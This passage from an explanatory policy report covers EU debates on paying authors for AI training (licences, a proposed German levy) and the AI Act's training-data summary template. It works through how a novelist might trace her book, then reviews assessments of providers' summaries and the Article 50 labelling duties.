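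In the same week, on 1 December, CULT adopted recommendations to the Commission with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions, according to Schlinger (2026) in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*. Hélder Sousa Silva, a Portuguese Christian Democrat, wants human creativity to come first in the Commission's planned AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors. The EPP Group says in *Europe must put human creativity at the heart of its AI ambitions* that artists must be able to "make a living from their talent". A strategy can direct money and attention to artists, but it cannot give them a legal claim against an AI company. The vote came more than two years after Verheyen left the chair, so it is evidence of the committee's present view and not of hers.

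### A licence or a levy

The proposals on payment differ in who would receive the money. Under an individual licence, the AI company pays the rights holder, which is often a publisher, record label or film studio. The author's payment then depends on their contract with the rights holder, and Trendacosta and Doctorow expected artists to lose out in those contracts.

With a collective licence, a society that has its members' authority negotiates for all of them and distributes the income under its own rules. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the judgment in the Suno case, refers to supplementary agreements that give GEMA the exclusive right to license music for use in AI systems, including training and output. GEMA had no such agreement with one of the composers. A voluntary system would exclude authors who belong to no society, such as many illustrators and bloggers, unless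 they joined one.

A levy, by contrast, makes payment a legal obligation, so nobody has to negotiate over particular works. Many EU countries already have one for private copying, included in the price of devices such as phones and printers. In November the German government proposed something similar for generative AI. According to Cornelißen, who cites a report by the news agency dpa, providers would pay when their systems generate texts, music or videos that compete with human work, even if no particular work is recognisable in the result. Hubig argues for charging when content is generated because EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the company trained the model. The levy would therefore avoid both the territorial problem and the difficulty of proving that a work was in the training data.

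The levy money would go through collecting societies, but only to rightsholders who let companies train on their works free of charge. An author who opted out would get none of it and would have to negotiate her own licences. For most authors the levy is probably worth more, since no AI company is likely to negotiate with them one by one. But authors would lose that money by opting out, which fits badly with the idea that they should be free to refuse.

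The plan leaves open what counts as competing content, for instance whether generated computer code does. Providers would probably pass the cost on to their customers. If the output cannot be traced to particular works, the societies also need another rule for dividing the money. They have their own interest in the plan, because they would deduct their administrative costs from a large new source of income. Robert Staats, a director of VG Wort, the German collecting society for texts, had outlined a similar payment a year earlier, speaking for himself.

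A levy does not have to pay individual authors. Creative Commons, which publishes the free licences of the same name, set out its points for the Commission's consultation in *Key Issues* (2026). It supports a levy-financed fund for the "open information ecosystem" but not a right to remuneration. Such a fund might support freely available knowledge, but a songwriter could not claim a share of it for her songs. Creative Commons also wants clearer and broader exceptions for research.

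*Wege zur KI Grundvergutung*, a German paper on a basic payment for authors and rightsholders, argues that the payment would also benefit the AI industry. Models need new human work to keep up with events and new forms of expression, and their output becomes flatter and worse if they only recombine the same material. This is a good reason for the industry as a whole to support authors, but a weaker one for any single company, which would benefit from new work even if only its competitors paid.

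Authors' organisations want both a licence and a levy. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' groups, wants prior consent as the rule, a licensing market for training and an additional payment on output. GEMA (2026) also wants the law to cover both training and output. Verheyen's 2025 amendments are closer to these demands than to the German government's plan, because they combine voluntary licences with a "complementary" payment without making authors give up one to receive the other.

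## Disclosure of training data and labelling of AI content

An author who wants a licence fee, or wants to check whether a company respected her opt-out, first has to find out whether the company copied her work. Her only starting point under the AI Act is the training-data summary that Article 53(1)(d) requires from every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The summary describes data mostly by source and rarely by individual work, so she often won't be able to tell from it whether her work was copied.

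The lack of such evidence may already affect the main European case on AI training. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice that the Hungarian court's questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed the questions anyway. His advice does not bind the Court, but if the judges agree that the questions are inadmissible, they may leave the law on training unsettled.

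### From protected works to all training content

The final Act kept the wider wording of the November 2023 compromise, so the summary covers all "content used for training", not only protected works. The duty also applies to all general-purpose models, including open-source ones, whereas Parliament's 2023 text limited it to generative AI.

Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main datasets and describing other sources in prose, and should take trade secrets into account. It should also help copyright holders enforce their rights. These aims conflict because copyright exists in individual works, and a broad description of a dataset rarely shows which works are in it.

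The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mostly favours breadth over detail. The Commission holds that disclosing individual works would go beyond a "summary". That is a natural reading of the word, although the phrase "sufficiently detailed" would probably have allowed the Commission to require more.

### The template

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. It had received more than 430 responses to its first consultation, and 111 stakeholders commented on a later draft. The AI Office discussed the draft with a working group of Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees. The notice does not mention CULT or JURI.

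The form begins with general information about the model, including the amount of each kind of data. For text, the form gives three ranges: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The company also describes the types of content, such as fiction or press articles, and gives the date of the latest data.

The main part of the form deals with where the data came from.

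**Public datasets** are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free, such as snapshots from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The company must name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as text or images, used for training. It can describe the rest in general terms.

**Licensed and other private data.** If a company has bought licences from rightsholders or their representatives, it only has to say so and tick the kinds of content covered. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the agreements because they signed them. This makes sense for a record label, but less so for a novelist whose publisher signed without telling her. For private datasets from other sources, the company must name the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describe them.

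For websites it has crawled, the company must name its crawlers, explain how they respond to paywalls and opt-out signals, and state when they collected the data. It must also list the top 10% of all domain names, ranked by the amount of content it scraped from them. Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

The company states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, such as email or social media, and describes those services. A songwriter who posts lyrics on a social network could learn that the network's owner trained on data from the network, but not whether that data included her posts.

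A company that trained its model on synthetic data, such as text or images generated by another AI model, must name that other model if it is on the market and link to its training-data summary if there is one. This matters to authors because a new model can learn from their works indirectly, through another model's output. If the other model is not on the market, the company may have to describe the data that model was trained on, so that it can't use synthetic data to avoid disclosure.

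The form also has a box for everything else, including books that a company has scanned itself. At the end, the company describes what it did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. Article 53(1)(d) concerns only training, so the form does not cover articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the model also learns from them.

### A novelist looks for her book

Suppose a novelist has put the full text of her novel on her own small website, and someone else has added it to a pirated collection of 200,000 books. The novel has about 100,000 words, or 130,000 tokens. A large AI company has scraped text from 5 million domains. It has also downloaded public text datasets with 10 trillion tokens in total, including the pirated collection. (All these figures are invented.)

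The company must list 500,000 of the 5 million domains it scraped. A site with one novel and a few blog posts is unlikely to be among them, but its absence wouldn't mean that the company hadn't scraped it. If she had used a blogging platform, the list might include the platform's domain without showing whether the crawler took her pages. Her best clue may be the crawler's name in her website's access logs, though a visit wouldn't prove that the company trained on what the crawler found.

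Her chances also depend on how the company ranks the domains. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each kind of content or to all of it together, and how companies should measure size. An hour of video can take up as much storage as a thousand novels in plain text, so if a company ranked all domains together by file size, video sites would push most writers' sites down the list.

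At 130,000 tokens per book, the pirated collection has 26 billion tokens. That is 0.26% of the company's public text data, far below the 3% at which it would have to name the collection. A line such as "other datasets include English-language books" might be enough. The company would have to name the collection only if its public text datasets totalled less than about 867 billion tokens. A company that uses more public data can therefore leave larger datasets unnamed.

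If the company had instead scraped the same books from a pirate website, that site would probably have enough text to rank in the top 10%, and the novelist would find its domain on the list. She could then check whether the site had her book.

For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used the content. This is voluntary, and it would not help her with the pirated collection, because the company downloaded that as a ready-made dataset.

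She would learn from a complete and honest summary that the company trained on English-language books, when it collected its data and how it says it handled opt-outs. An itemised list could show her the title of her novel and the collection it came from. That would be good evidence of copying, and since the collection was pirated, the company could hardly claim the lawful access that the mining exception requires. The list could also give the web address and collection date for the copy on her website, which would let her check whether her opt-out was in place when the company collected it.

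Such a list would be fairly easy to make for the books, since there are 200,000 titles compared with 500,000 domains. It would be harder for web pages, because a company can record each page's address but often won't know who wrote the text or owns the rights. The novelist could look up her own site, but she might miss a chapter that a fan had copied to another site.

### The dispute over detail

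Creators' groups had criticised the template before it was finished. In *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025), dated 12 May, the Creativity Works! coalition complained that rightsholders would not learn enough to assess whether a company had used their content, and that companies could easily get around the rules. Its members are mainly publishers, producers, broadcasters and sports leagues, which have more lawyers and larger catalogues than most authors. The final version did not satisfy the critics. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) accuses the Commission of giving way to the industry.

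The novelist's case supports the first complaint. The second complaint is also partly right, because the same works can appear under different headings with different thresholds. The Commission did anticipate one workaround, so a company must measure each public dataset as a whole and can't split it to stay below 3%.

The Commission says it had to protect trade secrets, including how companies select and combine their data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, argues that completed summaries would not reveal any meaningful secrets. They say the leading developers all start from nearly the same material, whatever they can get from the public web, so their domain lists would look almost identical. This is convincing for lists of domains. The trade-secret objection has some force against a public list of every work left after filtering, which would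 reveal more about a developer's methods. It is much weaker against a database that rightsholders can search for their own works, which is closer to what Verheyen and her co-signatories wanted in 2025.

The other defence is that full documentation is impractical. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI models, describes web-scale datasets in *EU Training Data Transparency* as "difficult to document systematically", especially in a static format. Some advocates of disclosure accepted limits too. Open Future (2024) had proposed listing the top 5% of domains, or 100,000, for each kind of content, rather than every page. But its list would have included weights showing how much each site mattered, which the Commission's list doesn't have to include.

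Martin Senftleben, a copyright professor in Amsterdam, goes further in his chapter of *Navigating the (Legal) Challenges of the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Arezzo, 2026). He thinks opt-outs, lists of training material and payment before training are likely to impede AI innovation, and proposes that companies pay when they bring finished systems to market. Like the levy the German government proposed, this would remove one of the main reasons for an itemised list, because authors would not need to prove that their work was used to be paid. However, an author who doesn't want her work used at all would still need to know whether a company had respected her refusal.

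### The first summaries

For the first few months, the largest developers mostly ignored the template. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released models in the second half of 2025 but, according to Open Future, published only short descriptions of the training data. OpenAI's was one sentence that mentioned public information from the internet, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers.

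For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points, grouped under transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%.

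In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. That seems right, although some of the small teams had less to disclose. The study marks the crawled-data section's usefulness as not applicable for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM.

The scores also mostly reflect how well a company filled in the Commission's form, rather than whether an author can trace her work. Even with a perfect summary, the novelist could still be unable to trace hers. Bria, an image model that its developer says was trained only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness, partly because the template requires so little information about licences.

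More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office could start to impose fines. On 7 August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported typical grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

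It found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most companies that used Common Crawl did not say which version, so people could not tell which snapshot to search for their pages. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. In practice, the novelist would not even have the list of 500,000 domains, and she would not always have a crawler's name to look for in her logs.

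The AI Accountability Lab later reported in *GPAI Training Transparency* that it had found 80 summaries and thought 46 more models needed one. The second figure is preliminary because related models can sometimes share a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Meta's Muse Spark got C and D+. Two small models from the French company Pleias, which share a summary, got A+ for both.

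The AI Office has started to act on the gaps. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had published no summary. This pressure could produce the missing domain lists, but it is unlikely to produce the itemised list that Parliament called for in March 2026, because the template does not require one and the Commission thinks Article 53(1)(d) doesn't either.

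### Labels under Article 50

Authors' organisations also want people to be able to tell human work from a machine's. Under Article 50(2), companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, for example with metadata in the file or an invisible watermark. A reader or listener will notice the mark only if a website or app detects it and displays a label. Metadata can also disappear when someone takes a screenshot.

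Whoever uses the system professionally is mainly responsible for visible disclosure. They must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper that does both need not label its AI-written articles.

If an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work contains deepfakes, it is enough to disclose their existence in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film could probably do this in its credits. In 2022, CULT wanted to exempt such works altogether. An AI-written novel, or a generated song that imitates nobody, generally needs no visible label. These works are the most likely to compete with human authors' work, so Article 50 does little for a writer who wants readers to know which books people wrote.

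Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content, but those that don't sign must still meet the marking duty. Anthropic has signed the code and published a plan to implement it, according to Revera's *Anthropic Adopts EU Practices on Labeling AI-Generated Content*.

The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments gave some companies more time. The Commission had proposed that generative systems already on the market by that date have until 2 February 2027. On 5 March 2026, CULT adopted an opinion that would have removed this delay, by 18 votes to none with three abstentions. The rapporteur was Emma Rafowicz, a French Social Democrat. Verheyen is not in Parliament's published roll call, so the opinion is not evidence of her view.

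Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the package on 7 May, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The older systems got until 2 December 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. This was two months less than the Commission had wanted. The duty to disclose deepfakes kept its original date of 2 August.
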